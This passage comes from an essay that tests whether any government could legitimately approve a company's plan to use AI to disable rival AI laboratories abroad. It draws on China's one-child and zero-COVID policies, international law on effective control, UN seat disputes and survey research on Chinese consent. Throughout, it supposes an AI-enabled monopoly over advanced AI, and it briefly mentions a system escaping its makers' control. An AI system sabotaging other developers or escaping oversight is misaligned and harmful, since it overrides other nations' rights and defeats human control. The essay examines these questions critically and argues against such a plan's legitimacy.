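The promotion system helped to hide the mistake. Local officials who missed their birth targets could lose any chance of promotion, so they had good reason to underreport births. The 2000 census implied a fertility rate of 1.22 children per woman, far below the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. Officials assumed that families and local governments were hiding children, and for years they used a figure of about 1.8 instead. Because everyone knew the data were distorted, nobody could use them to prove that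 the policy was unnecessary.

A group of Chinese demographers began petitioning the government in 2004. The leadership announced a partial relaxation in November 2013 and a general two-child policy on October 29, 2015, thirty-five years after the open letter and more than twenty years after fertility had fallen below replacement. Births rose to 17.9 million in 2016 but fell to 9.5 million by 2024. Fertility also fell sharply in South Korea and Thailand without such a rule, so the policy probably explains only part of this decline, and much of the coercion families suffered probably achieved nothing. Democracies can be as slow to correct themselves. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws that began in 1907 and in some cases lasted into the 1970s.

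The test case has much in common with the 1980 decision. In both, a few technical experts bring the leadership an alarming long-range forecast and propose a drastic remedy, and people with milder proposals have little chance to be heard. The harm from a mistake would also be slow and hard to see, because nobody can count the medicines a London laboratory would have discovered if it had stayed open.

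### Zero-COVID

The leadership acted faster in the second decision. After concealing the outbreak in its first weeks, the authorities locked down Wuhan on January 23, 2020, and stopped almost all transmission in the country within about two months. For the next two years, mass testing, quarantine and closed borders kept deaths very low while other countries lost hundreds of thousands of people. On this record, the Chinese government could fairly claim to have handled the emergency better than most democracies.

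The zero-Covid policy stopped working well when the much more contagious Omicron variant arrived. Shanghai, a city of 25 million, was locked down for two months from late March 2022, and many residents ran short of food. On May 5 the Standing Committee told officials to struggle against anyone who distorted, doubted or denied the policy. Five days later the head of the World Health Organization said that the policy was not sustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. Li Qiang, who was in charge of Shanghai during the lockdown, became the country's second-ranking leader in October. His promotion may have rewarded him for carrying out Beijing's policy, or the leadership may have forgiven the problems in Shanghai because the rest of his career was strong.

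The government relaxed some zero-COVID rules on November 11, 2022. Protests after a fatal apartment fire in Urumqi later that month made public discontent impossible to ignore, and on December 7 the government ended most of the remaining controls. It was poorly prepared. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster vaccination, and pharmacies soon ran out of fever medicine. The authorities reported about 83,000 hospital deaths by early February 2023. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao and colleagues, 2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. The estimate relied on university obituaries and internet searches, so its range is wide, from 0.7 to 4.4 million. On the central estimate, China still lost a smaller share of its people to the pandemic than the United States did.

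China's leaders abandoned zero-COVID roughly eight months after the Shanghai lockdown, but took thirty-five years to end the one-child policy. Part of the reason is that lockdowns hurt hundreds of millions of people in China at once, including residents of its richest cities, while local governments were running out of money to pay for testing. The leaders had ignored critics and censored a foreign expert, but they had to respond to this pressure. If they stopped every other AI developer, most of the people harmed would live abroad and couldn't protest in China or strain its provincial budgets.

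The leadership could also repeal the birth limits or reopen the cities whenever it chose, although it couldn't bring back those who had died or give couples the children they had not been allowed to have. In the test case, the actor could in principle let the other laboratories resume work, but their teams would have scattered, and a leadership with a monopoly would have strong reasons to keep it. If the mistake was instead to trust a system that then escaped its makers' control, reversing the decision after eight months, or even a week, might make no difference.

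## What international law grants a government in control of its territory

Under international law, a body that in fact governs a country can generally act for it abroad, whether it came to power through an election, a revolution or a coup. Lawyers call this test effective control. The leadership in Beijing passes it easily, despite having a poor claim to be decent by Rawls's standards, and it makes no difference whether its members rose by ability or by loyalty. The test case depends on how much a government gains by passing.

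### Costa Rica under Tinoco

The standard authority is an arbitration between Great Britain and Costa Rica. The sole arbitrator, William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States and a former president, gave his award in October 1923. It appears as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923) in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards.

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army to overthrow President Alfredo González, saying that González was seeking re-election in breach of the constitution. Tinoco then held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and brought in a new constitution. For two years nobody in Costa Rica seriously contested his rule. Opposition grew in 1919, and that August he resigned and left for Europe. A year later the restored Congress passed a Law of Nullities, which canceled his government's contracts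 with private parties and some of the banknotes it had issued. The law harmed two British companies. One held an oil concession from 1918, and the other, the Royal Bank of Canada, held 998,000 colones in the canceled notes.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never led a real government, because he took and kept power in violation of the constitution of 1871. Taft answered that a revolution always breaks the old constitution, so Costa Rica's argument would mean that no revolution could produce a government. He asked instead whether everyone in the territory recognized Tinoco's control, whether any rival body claimed to govern, and whether his administration did what governments usually do. Under Tinoco, the courts had sat, Congress had passed laws, and no rival body had claimed to govern.

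Costa Rica also pointed out that the United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused to recognize Tinoco, although twenty other states had recognized him. Taft accepted that such a refusal is usually good evidence that a regime lacks control. But the American government had refused because it disapproved of the way Tinoco came to power, and its wartime allies had probably followed its lead. Their refusal was therefore weak evidence about who was running Costa Rica. Britain could also still rely on Tinoco's acts, because its refusal had not led the restored government to act to its own detriment.

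Taft did give some weight to the people's attitude. He noted that a committee of the restored government, in a report calling for Tinoco's indictment, had admitted that the country applauded his election, and he treated this as evidence that the public had acquiesced. But acquiescence is a low standard, and people who are afraid to object can meet it.

The Communist Party leadership heads the government of mainland China under Taft's test. A foreign minister who thinks it has no right to rule must still treat its signature on a treaty as China's. An American president passes the test just as easily, and his election gives him no advantage under it.

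### Why the companies still lost

Britain lost the case even though Taft accepted these general arguments. He then asked whether each claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government, leaving aside the Law of Nullities and the old constitution.

The bank's claim arose from transactions in the regime's last weeks. By the summer of 1919 Tinoco was ruling under martial law and running out of money. In July the treasury deposited a million colones in makeshift notes at the bank, which agreed to keep them out of circulation, and the government began to draw on the account. On August 2 the treasury minister wrote two checks for $100,000 each. One covered the head of state's expenses on a coming trip abroad. The other paid Tinoco's brother in advance for four years' salary and office costs at the legation in Italy. The bank exchanged the checks for drafts payable in New York, including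 one for $20,000 in Tinoco's own name.

Taft held that the bank had to show it had supplied money for the government's legitimate use. He concluded that the bank knew its money would support a falling ruler in exile, and that Costa Rica did not have to repay it.

The oil concession was invalid under Tinoco's own constitution of 1917. Both chambers of Congress had to approve it because it exempted the company from certain taxes, but only the Chamber of Deputies had done so.

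A government in effective control can therefore bind its country, but only through acts that have a public purpose and comply with its own law. An approval meant mainly to keep the leaders in office would resemble the checks of August 2. China's constitution gives the National People's Congress the power to decide on war and peace, so if the plan in the test case amounted to an act of war, seven Party leaders could not properly approve it alone. The American version might fail in the same way, because federal law forbids a president to authorize a covert action that violates the Constitution or a statute.

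Because of these limits, a country doesn't have to honor its rulers' improper promises, but it remains liable to foreign victims. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for wrongs its officials commit even when they exceed their powers. A future Chinese government might be free to disown the deal with the company, but it would still owe compensation to London and Seoul.

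### Estrada's doctrine and Franck's challenge

The American refusal to recognize Tinoco was part of a wider movement. In 1907 five Central American republics had agreed not to recognize a government that came from a coup until free elections had restored constitutional order. But as Taft noted, every signatory except Nicaragua recognized Tinoco after his election.

Genaro Estrada, Mexico's foreign secretary, rejected the practice of recognizing governments in 1930. The United States had refused to recognize Mexico's government from 1920 to 1923 while pressing the claims of American oil companies and landowners. Estrada called the practice insulting because it allows foreign governments to rule on another country's internal affairs. Mexico would keep or withdraw its diplomats without commenting on who deserved to govern. Many governments later adopted similar policies, including Britain's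 in 1980. Mexico made an exception for Spain, refusing to deal with Franco and keeping relations with the exiled Republican government until 1977.

The Estrada doctrine and the effective control test both treat a country's choice of rulers as its own business. The doctrine is a rule of diplomatic courtesy between governments, whereas the test determines which body counts as a country's government.

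The legal scholar Thomas Franck challenged this view in *The Emerging Right to Democratic Governance* (1992). He argued that governments were coming to need the consent of their people to be legitimate internationally. He drew on the older right of peoples to self-determination, on freedom of expression, and on a newer right to take part in free elections, set out in Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He observed that by late 1991 more than 110 governments had committed to open, multiparty elections.

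If Franck is right, Beijing has a poor legal claim to speak even for China. But China signed the covenant in 1998 and has never ratified it, so Article 25 doesn't bind China as treaty law. Franck's rule could bind the country only as customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Later writers have examined whether states in fact do this.

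### Has democracy become a legal requirement?

Gathii (2015), in *Introduction to the AJIL Unbound Symposium on Recognition of Governments*, summarizes a debate among seven international lawyers. Erika de Wet opened it with a study of state practice, mainly in Africa. She found that no customary rule against recognizing undemocratic governments had emerged, despite the enthusiasm of the 1990s. Jure Vidmar agreed that a government's claim to represent its state still rests mainly on control. He added that when neither side in a conflict controls the whole territory, states may also take human rights into account.

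Christina Cerna relied on treaties to reach the opposite conclusion. She argued that the Charter of the Organization of American States, the Inter-American Democratic Charter and similar instruments in Europe and Africa had replaced effective control with democratic legitimacy and respect for human rights. Vasiliki Saranti argued more modestly that such a rule was becoming regional custom in the Americas.

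Cerna's argument holds for the states that accepted those instruments, but it has an odd result in the test case. A regional rule of this kind would bind the United States, which belongs to the Organization of American States, but not China, which belongs to no comparable body.

Roth's *Whither Democratic Legitimism?* (2015) offers the fullest explanation of why control still counts. It describes a government as the agent of its state, the body that asserts the state's rights and incurs its obligations. Other countries may avoid formal statements of recognition, but they have to decide whether a body is the authentic agent whenever a legal question depends on it. The decision can have large financial consequences. In 2011 Libya's rebels won recognition from major states and gained access to Libyan assets in foreign banks. In 2012 President Obama recognized a Syrian opposition coalition as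 the legitimate representative of the Syrian people, but the State Department explained the next day that this was a political step, not a legal one.

Roth argues that foreign intervention usually serves the intervener, and that people can be presumed to see it that way. In his phrase, political communities have "the right to be ruled by their own thugs", though he doesn't think that the winners of civil wars deserve to rule. He allows an exception when governments of very different ideologies all agree that a population has manifestly repudiated its rulers.

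Roth is skeptical of anything broader, because sincere democrats often disagree about which side of a crisis is the democratic one. In 1992 the Algerian army canceled an election that illiberal Islamists were about to win. In 2009 the Honduran army removed an elected president with the support of the legislature and the courts. He thinks people who disagree about such cases also disagree about what democracy is for, and that no court or foreign ministry can settle the matter for them.

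A presumption of acquiescence favors dictators, since those who imprison the most critics will seem to have the most acceptance. This is a serious weakness in the rule as an account of domestic legitimacy. As an account of relations between countries, however, the rule also constrains Beijing in the test case. On Roth's account, outsiders must respect the Chinese government because a people should be free from foreign rule, and the same reason protects the people of Britain, South Korea and Nigeria from Chinese rule.

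Under the rule, a government also doesn't gain the right to govern another country by taking control of it. Roth calls the test "effective control through internal processes". When Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, its army controlled the whole territory, but the Security Council still declared the annexation null and void. An actor who used AI to control what laboratories in London could do would have power over them, but that power would not make it their government.

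### Disputed seats at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides every year whose diplomats represent each member state. A Credentials Committee of nine states examines the diplomats' credentials and reports to the Assembly, which makes the final decision. In 1950 the Assembly recommended that, when rival authorities claim a seat, it should consider the purposes of the UN Charter and the circumstances of each case. It did not make control of territory the only test, and in several disputes the authority in control has lost.

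| Country | In control | In the UN seat |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1949–1971 | Communist government in Beijing | Nationalist government on Taiwan |
| Cambodia, 1979–1990 | Government installed by Vietnam | Khmer Rouge, later with allies |
| Haiti, 1991–1994 | Military | Envoys of the elected president |
| Venezuela, from 2019 | Government in Caracas | Government in Caracas |
| Afghanistan, from 2021 | Taliban | Envoys of the former republic |
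| Myanmar, from 2021 | Military, in part of the country | Ambassador of the elected government |

The exceptions are less common than the table makes them look. Most governments that seize power take over the seat without a contest, as Egypt's did after the 2013 coup and Thailand's did after the 2014 coup.

The Communists won the civil war on the Chinese mainland in 1949, and Chiang Kai-shek's government retreated to Taiwan. It kept China's seat in the UN General Assembly and its permanent seat on the Security Council, so a government that controlled some 8 million people held a veto in the name of more than 500 million. In 1955 it used that veto to keep Mongolia out of the UN.

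Through the 1950s the United States persuaded the Assembly to postpone the question of China's seat every year. From 1961 it relied on a resolution that made any change an "important question", which required a two-thirds majority. In 1970 a proposal to seat Beijing got a majority, 51 votes to 49, but fell short of two-thirds. On October 25, 1971, the Assembly voted 59 to 55 against requiring two-thirds again, and then passed Resolution 2758 by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution restored China's rights in the UN to the People's Republic, recognized its representatives as the only legitimate ones, and expelled Chiang's. The government in Beijing had not held an election in the meantime, but many newly independent states had joined the UN, and the United States had become more interested in good relations with China.

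UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 doesn't mention Taiwan. Beijing says it settled the island's status as part of China, but the governments in Taipei and Washington reject that reading. The resolution recognized the government in Beijing as China's representative at the UN, and gave it no authority over any other member.

Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed at least a million and a half people. The new government soon controlled most of the country, but it owed its position to a foreign army. In September 1979 the UN General Assembly voted 71 to 35 to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat, with both China and the United States in favor. The vote did not give Pol Pot's diplomats any moral standing to speak for Cambodians.

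Haiti is the best case for Franck's view. Jean-Bertrand Aristide won the presidency with about two-thirds of the vote in December 1990, in an election the UN helped observe. The army overthrew him the following September. The UN General Assembly demanded his return, and his diplomats kept Haiti's UN seat. In July 1994 the Security Council authorized member states to use all necessary means to remove the military leaders. American troops landed in September, and Aristide came back in October.

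The Council described the situation as unique and requiring an exceptional response, the kind of wording governments use when they want to avoid setting a precedent. China abstained. Roth groups Haiti with Sierra Leone, where an ousted elected president returned to power in 1998, and regards both as modest exceptions in which nobody could plausibly claim that the population accepted the regime. He finds the intervention in Côte d'Ivoire harder to fit into this group, because the president whom foreign forces helped remove in 2011 had lost the election by only 54 percent to 46.

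**Afghanistan.** The Taliban have controlled practically the whole country since taking Kabul in August 2021. Infobae's *Talibanes denuncian que su exclusión del asiento afgano en la ONU* (2026) reports that Suhail Shaheen, their nominee for UN representative, claims the seat on the basis of that control. Naseer Ahmad Faiq, the envoy of the former republic, told the Security Council in September 2026 that control of territory is not political legitimacy. The Taliban also failed to get the seat when they first held power, from 1996 to 2001, although they controlled most of the country.

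VOA's *Afghanistan marks 80 years at U.N. as Taliban are denied country’s seat* notes that only Russia has recognized the Taliban government, though several countries work with it. China accepted a Taliban ambassador in January 2024 without formally recognizing his government. The UN Credentials Committee has put off deciding who holds Afghanistan's seat year after year. Faiq still holds it, but it has been of limited use to him. According to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*, he missed his September 2026 address for what he called a technical reason, leaving Afghanistan again without a speech in the annual debate.

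Myanmar's army overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government in February 2021. Kyaw Moe Tun, the UN ambassador her government had appointed, opposed the coup and refused to give up his post. TRT World's *Afghanistan, Myanmar won't be let into UN for now* reports that in December the UN credentials committee deferred its decision on who should represent the country. The committee deferred again in 2022, and by then Myanmar's representation at the UN was already inconsistent. TRT World's *UN again blocks Myanmar military from taking UN seat* reports that Kyaw Moe Tun sat in the General Assembly while Myanmar's seat on the Human Rights Council stood empty.

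In the winter of 2025–26 the military held elections without Suu Kyi's party, which its election commission had dissolved, and a military-backed government took office. In September 2026 that government announced that it had revoked Kyaw Moe Tun's status. But according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026), the committee deferred its decision again, and he remained in place at the Assembly's session on December 2. The committee's members included China, Russia and the United States.

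DVB, an independent Burmese broadcaster, published a Burmese-language analysis of why neither China nor Russia objected. A campaigner quoted in it thinks both expected the military to lose badly if the whole Assembly voted, which would have given the opposition a diplomatic victory. Deferral avoided that and left the legal position open. The analysis also reports that observers see the military's long failure to win the seat as evidence of how little territory it controls. Myanmar is therefore a weaker exception to effective control than Afghanistan.

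In January 2019 the United States recognized Juan Guaidó, the speaker of Venezuela's National Assembly, as interim president, and more than fifty governments eventually did the same. Nicolás Maduro kept control of the army and the ministries, and the UN continued to accept his diplomats. Guaidó's fellow legislators ended his interim government after four years. After the July 2024 election, the opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had beaten Maduro by about two to one, but Maduro began another term.

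On January 3, 2026, American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. President Trump said the United States would run the country until a transition, but Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and the Trump administration dealt with her and not with González. The United States had spent years denying Maduro's legitimacy, yet it chose to work with the person who had control. Soon afterwards, Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Venezuela had lost its vote in the Assembly because of unpaid dues and had to pay at least $115.7 million to vote again.

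UN practice suggests that members sometimes refuse to reward a coup but rarely agree on why. They have no settled rule that only elected governments may speak for their people. Such a rule would bar China, which has not held a competitive national election since 1949, from the committee that reviews delegates' credentials.

### What recognition confers

A recognized government represents its state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state to a treaty without presenting special authorization. The state is then bound by the treaty, even after another government takes over.

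The state also answers for what its government does. On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2016 and 2017. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the court ordered Myanmar to provide reparations. The army carried out the killings, but the judgment binds the country, including any democratic government that replaces the present one. Earlier in the case, the military's lawyers represented Myanmar in The Hague while an ambassador the military wanted to dismiss represented it at the United Nations in New York. The court's president explained in 2022 that the parties before it are states, not particular governments.

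In the test case, if a company in Hangzhou disabled foreign laboratories on its own initiative, China might be liable only for failing to stop it. If the company acted on the leadership's instructions, its conduct would count as China's. Approval after the fact can have the same effect. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 without clear orders from the government, and Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that his endorsement had turned it into an act of the Iranian state. Approval from Beijing or Washington would make a whole country responsible for what one company did, but it wouldn't make the act lawful.

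The approval also would not bind anyone abroad. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. Even if Xi and the American president signed a treaty giving one company control of advanced AI, it would not bind Nigeria, so an informal approval by one of them could hardly do so.

### Sovereign equality and the duty not to intervene

The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members. It forbids them to threaten or use force against each other's territory or political independence, and customary law forbids intervention more generally. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice explained that an intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political or economic system.

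The plan in the test case would probably be an unlawful intervention, because Britain has the right to decide whether to allow AI laboratories and disabling them would override its decision. Lawyers dispute whether a cyber operation that injures nobody can be a use of force, but it can be an unlawful intervention even if it is not. China would find it especially awkward to deny this, since it has argued for years that sovereignty extends to cyberspace.

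The actor's best reply is that dangerous AI isn't a purely domestic matter. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, brought after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors, the court held that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. If the laboratories in London really endanger everyone, Britain may be breaking a similar duty by letting them continue. Other governments could then take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, taken to make the offender comply. But countermeasures must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, so a permanent monopoly would not qualify.

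International law may also excuse an otherwise unlawful act in an emergency, much as a person may be excused for breaking down the door of a burning house. Under the articles on state responsibility, a state may plead necessity if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states affected or of the international community. In both cases, the excuse is temporary, and whoever caused the damage may still have to pay for it.

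Hungary pleaded necessity after it abandoned a Danube dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia, arguing that the project threatened its water supply and environment. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997 because the dangers were neither certain enough nor imminent. It added that the state concerned is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for necessity are met. A leadership in Beijing or Washington that relied on a forecast of catastrophe would have to prove the danger to someone else. It would be even harder to prove that stopping every rival was the only way to prevent the catastrophe.

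### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council does have legal power over people everywhere. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, members agree that the Council "acts on their behalf" in carrying out its responsibility for peace and security, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. If it finds a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions or authorize force.

The Council has also made rules for the whole world. Resolution 1373, which it passed two weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. The Council could in principle do the same for advanced AI, for example by ordering every state to stop training systems above a set level of capability.

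A Security Council order of this kind would come much closer to standing than anything the Standing Committee or the president could approve alone. Nigeria accepted these terms when it joined the UN in 1960, it has served five two-year terms on the Council, and the schoolteacher in Lagos can vote for the government that represents her there. The connection is thin, because five countries hold permanent seats as a result of who won the Second World War, Nigeria could not realistically leave, and the Council hears governments and not their citizens. But she could name the agreement that gave the Council its power, which she can't do for Beijing or Washington.

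China's permanent seat on the UN Security Council lets it stop the Council from acting but not make it act. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In January 2007 a draft resolution calling on Myanmar's military rulers to end their repression won nine votes, but China and Russia vetoed it. Their vetoes did not require any state to support those rulers.

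If China's leadership approved the plan in the test case and other governments asked the Council to order China to reverse it, China could still veto the order, just as the United States could in the American version. Since 2022 the Assembly has met to debate every veto, but it can only recommend a response. The veto is a great practical advantage, though it gives nobody else a reason to accept what China has done.

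When the Council imposes a measure with no end date, any permanent member can also veto a later attempt to lift it. In the 1990s the United States and Britain prevented an end to the sanctions on Iraq long after other members had turned against them. If the Council, persuaded that catastrophe was near, authorized a Chinese company to halt all rival AI development and set no time limit, China could keep the authorization in force for decades against the wishes of the other fourteen members. An authorization that expired every year unless nine members voted to renew it would avoid this problem.

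### Sovereigns as trustees

International law also places duties on governments toward people they don't govern. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti develops this idea in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). He thinks countries now resemble apartments in a crowded building of about two hundred families, where what one household does affects the others. In his view, the traditional picture of a sovereign state as a large private estate, whose owner may ignore the neighbors, no longer fits.

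Benvenisti gives three grounds for the duties. People can determine their own future only if decision-makers elsewhere consider how their choices affect them. Human beings have equal moral worth, so a system that divides them among states has to answer to all of them. And each state excludes everyone else from its share of the Earth's resources, so it owes outsiders some justification.

The duties he derives are modest. A government must consider how its decisions affect foreigners, let them be heard, and give reasons. It may still put its own citizens first in most cases, but it should accommodate foreigners when its citizens would lose nothing by it. He doesn't limit these duties to elected governments, so they apply to Xi and the American president alike.

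In Benvenisti's account, a government acting as trustee has power only over its own territory and people, and the trust restricts how it uses that power. The trust therefore gives it no grounds for taking control of somebody else's laboratories. Strong governments may still use the idea of trusteeship to justify such control. After the First World War, European powers called their rule over African and Asian territories a sacred trust, and under that name Britain governed Tanganyika and France governed Syria. A leadership that stopped all rival AI development could also say it was holding the technology in trust for humanity.

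Enforcement is a more practical difficulty, since no court can compel Beijing or Washington to hear a Nigerian objection. Outsiders do sometimes manage to hold a government to its duties. Gambia had no direct connection to the crimes in Myanmar, but it was able to bring a case against Myanmar because it belonged to the Genocide Convention. But the judgment came nine years after the massacres of 2017. In the test case, the laboratories would have closed and the monopoly would be in place long before any court could rule.

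To meet Benvenisti's duties, a government would therefore have to tell London, Seoul and Lagos what it feared, publish the evidence, and listen to their proposals before it made the decision. The plan in the test case depends on surprise, so neither the Standing Committee nor the president could carry it out without breaking the duty to hear outsiders.

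## What surveys show about consent, in China and abroad

William Howard Taft treated applause for Tinoco's election as evidence that Costa Ricans had acquiesced in his rule. China's leadership can point to better evidence. Researchers have surveyed tens of thousands of Chinese citizens, and most say they are satisfied with their government. An essay in American Affairs, a US policy journal, treats such mass support as one reason the Chinese system has lasted without liberal democracy. If the support is real, it might stand in for elections and let the Party speak for China. China is also now more popular than the United States in much of the world, so its defenders could try to extend the argument to people it doesn't govern.

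### What Chinese citizens tell interviewers

The longest series of surveys comes from the Ash Center at Harvard University. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports on eight rounds of face-to-face interviews between 2003 and 2016, in which a Chinese polling company questioned more than 31,000 people in cities and villages. Respondents rated each level of government from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). The table gives the share who answered 3 or 4.

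| Level of government | 2003 | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86% | 96% | 93% |
| Province | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| County | 52% | 75% | 74% |
| Township | 44% | 62% | 70% |

Fear alone can't easily explain these answers. In 2003 about half the respondents told a stranger that they were dissatisfied with their township government. Satisfaction also rose most among poorer people and in inland regions, where the government was extending public services. The share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32 percent in 2005 to 83 percent in 2011. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that opinions respond mostly to real changes in people's lives, although they acknowledge that censorship and propaganda are widespread. But it is safer to complain about a township government than about national leaders, so honest answers about the township don't prove that people were equally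 honest about the national leadership.

The Chinese government watches opinion polling closely and doesn't let foreign firms conduct surveys themselves, according to the Harvard Gazette (2020), the university's news site. Officials had reason to like Harvard's results, and in July 2020 the Ministry of Commerce reposted Cunningham and colleagues' abstract on its website.

The Harvard interviews ended before the leadership abolished the presidential term limit and before the pandemic. Later surveys that asked directly got similar answers. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6 percent of Chinese respondents said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government, and in an online survey in June 2020, 94 percent supported Xi's leadership. Some newer surveys have kept to safer subjects. *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, by Dong, Kafura and colleagues,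 reports on interviews about trade and the economy from the spring of 2025. *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, describes another survey, whose designers asked only about foreign policy to avoid sensitivities around domestic politics. This suggests that they doubted whether people could safely answer questions about the leadership.

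### How a list experiment works

Surveys can sometimes measure a group's opinions without revealing any one person's. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users between April and June 2018. A randomly chosen group saw a list of four items: neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Others saw the same four items plus "the central government". Respondents reported how many items they trusted, but not which ones, so an answer of "three" to the longer list doesn't reveal whether that person trusts the government.

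Because people are assigned to the lists at random, both groups should trust the same number of the four shared items on average, and any difference between their averages must come from the added item. Suppose 500 people see the short list and trust 2.1 items on average, while 500 others see the long list and trust 2.8. The difference is 0.7, so about 70 percent of people trust the central government. If 92 percent say they trust it when asked directly by an interviewer, the direct question overstates trust by about 22 points.

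The method has two weaknesses. Someone who trusts all five items reveals their answer to the sensitive one, so the list includes drug users, whom few people trust. The estimates are also imprecise. If individual answers in the example typically differ from the average by about 0.9, the margin of error is around 11 points, compared with about 4 for a direct question to 500 people.

Nicholson and Huang report that Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) used a list experiment and found that 25 percentage points more people lacked confidence in the central government than said so when asked directly. The online respondents in that experiment were younger, richer, better educated and more urban than the population. Other researchers tried to correct for this with two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020, balanced by age, gender, income and province to match the 2010 census.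 They found that direct questions overstated support for the Party by more than 25 points on average. The table includes the main 2020 results, Nicholson and Huang's results, and an earlier list experiment by the political scientist Wenfang Tang.

| Survey | Statement | Agree when asked directly | Agree in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, face to face | I trust the central government | 92% | 88% |
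| 2018, online | I trust the central government | 90% | 77% |
| 2018, online | I trust my local government | 72% | 67% |
| 2018, online | I support ending the term limit | 60% | 37% |
| 2020, online | I support Xi's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| 2020, online | The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| 2020, online | China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |

Tang's result differs most from the others, possibly because he worked in an earlier, somewhat freer period. His method may also have protected respondents less well. An official could check some of the statements he used, such as whether the respondent attends a sports match every week, and interviewers in other face-to-face surveys have seen people count list items on their fingers. The 2020 figures might still be too high, since online respondents may suspect that the government is watching. In Russia,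 a similar experiment lowered measured support for Vladimir Putin by only 7 points, and the average drop across authoritarian countries is about 14.

*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021), however, reasons that frightened people would often decline to answer questions about their rulers, and finds that in many authoritarian countries they decline no more often than people in democracies do. But it finds more self-censorship where the chief executive faces no electoral competition, as in China. *The Autocratic Trust Bias* (Tannenberg 2017) analyzed answers from more than 80,000 people in 36 African countries. In the more autocratic countries, but not the more democratic ones, people who thought the government had commissioned the survey gave noticeably biased answers about the government. Nicholson and Huang found that people who care more about the impression they make also overstate their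 trust in the central government, so some exaggeration may come from politeness rather than fear.

Between half and three-quarters of Chinese people probably support their government. That is far below 93 percent, but it is more support than many elected leaders have.

### Approval is an opinion and consent is an act

Approval is a favorable opinion of someone, while consent is an act that permits them to do something they otherwise may not do. A patient's opinion of her surgeon does not show whether she has agreed to an operation. Consent counts only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, has a real alternative, and is free to refuse.

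Nicholson and Huang surveyed Chinese opinion within weeks after China abolished its presidential term limit. About 77 percent trusted the central government, but only an estimated 37 percent of those who took a side supported the change. That estimate is rough, and the researchers say only that they found no evidence of majority support. Still, many people who trusted the government evidently did not support one of its most important decisions. They would have even less reason to feel bound by a decision on foreign AI laboratories that nobody had told them about.

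An election also has consequences that a survey lacks. If most Americans turn against a president, they can vote his party out of office. If support for China's leaders fell to 30 percent in a list experiment, no member of the Standing Committee would lose his post. A high survey rating therefore can't substitute for winning an election, even if every answer is honest.

Surveys can show part of what people know. *Overestimation of the Level of Democracy Among Citizens in Nondemocracies* (Yeung 2022) finds that people in nondemocracies commonly think their country is more democratic than it is. Democracy Without Borders, an advocacy organization, warns that favorable answers in countries with restricted media may reflect what the state has told people. People may therefore answer honestly but be uninformed. Americans can find out much more about their government than Chinese people can about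 theirs, but they would know no more about a secret plan.

Surveys are much less useful for showing whether people have a real alternative. Harvard's interviewers asked people to rate the only government available to them, and a rating of 4 doesn't show whom the respondent would have chosen in a competitive election. Bell's proposed referendum might have answered that question if the ballot had offered a clear alternative. Americans choose between candidates, but in the test case no candidate has offered them a choice between stopping every foreign laboratory and negotiating.

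List experiments are most informative about whether people are free to refuse. In the 2020 surveys, only 8 percent of those who told researchers directly that they wouldn't protest gave fear as the reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40 percent of all respondents indicated that fear of repression kept them from protesting. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) reports an experiment in Kazakhstan which found that people who believe they are under surveillance become less willing to express political views. Self-censorship also occurs in democracies, and Gibson (2025) cites evidence that it has increased massively among Americans and Germans over several decades. But Americans who keep quiet at work can still vote as they like in secret.

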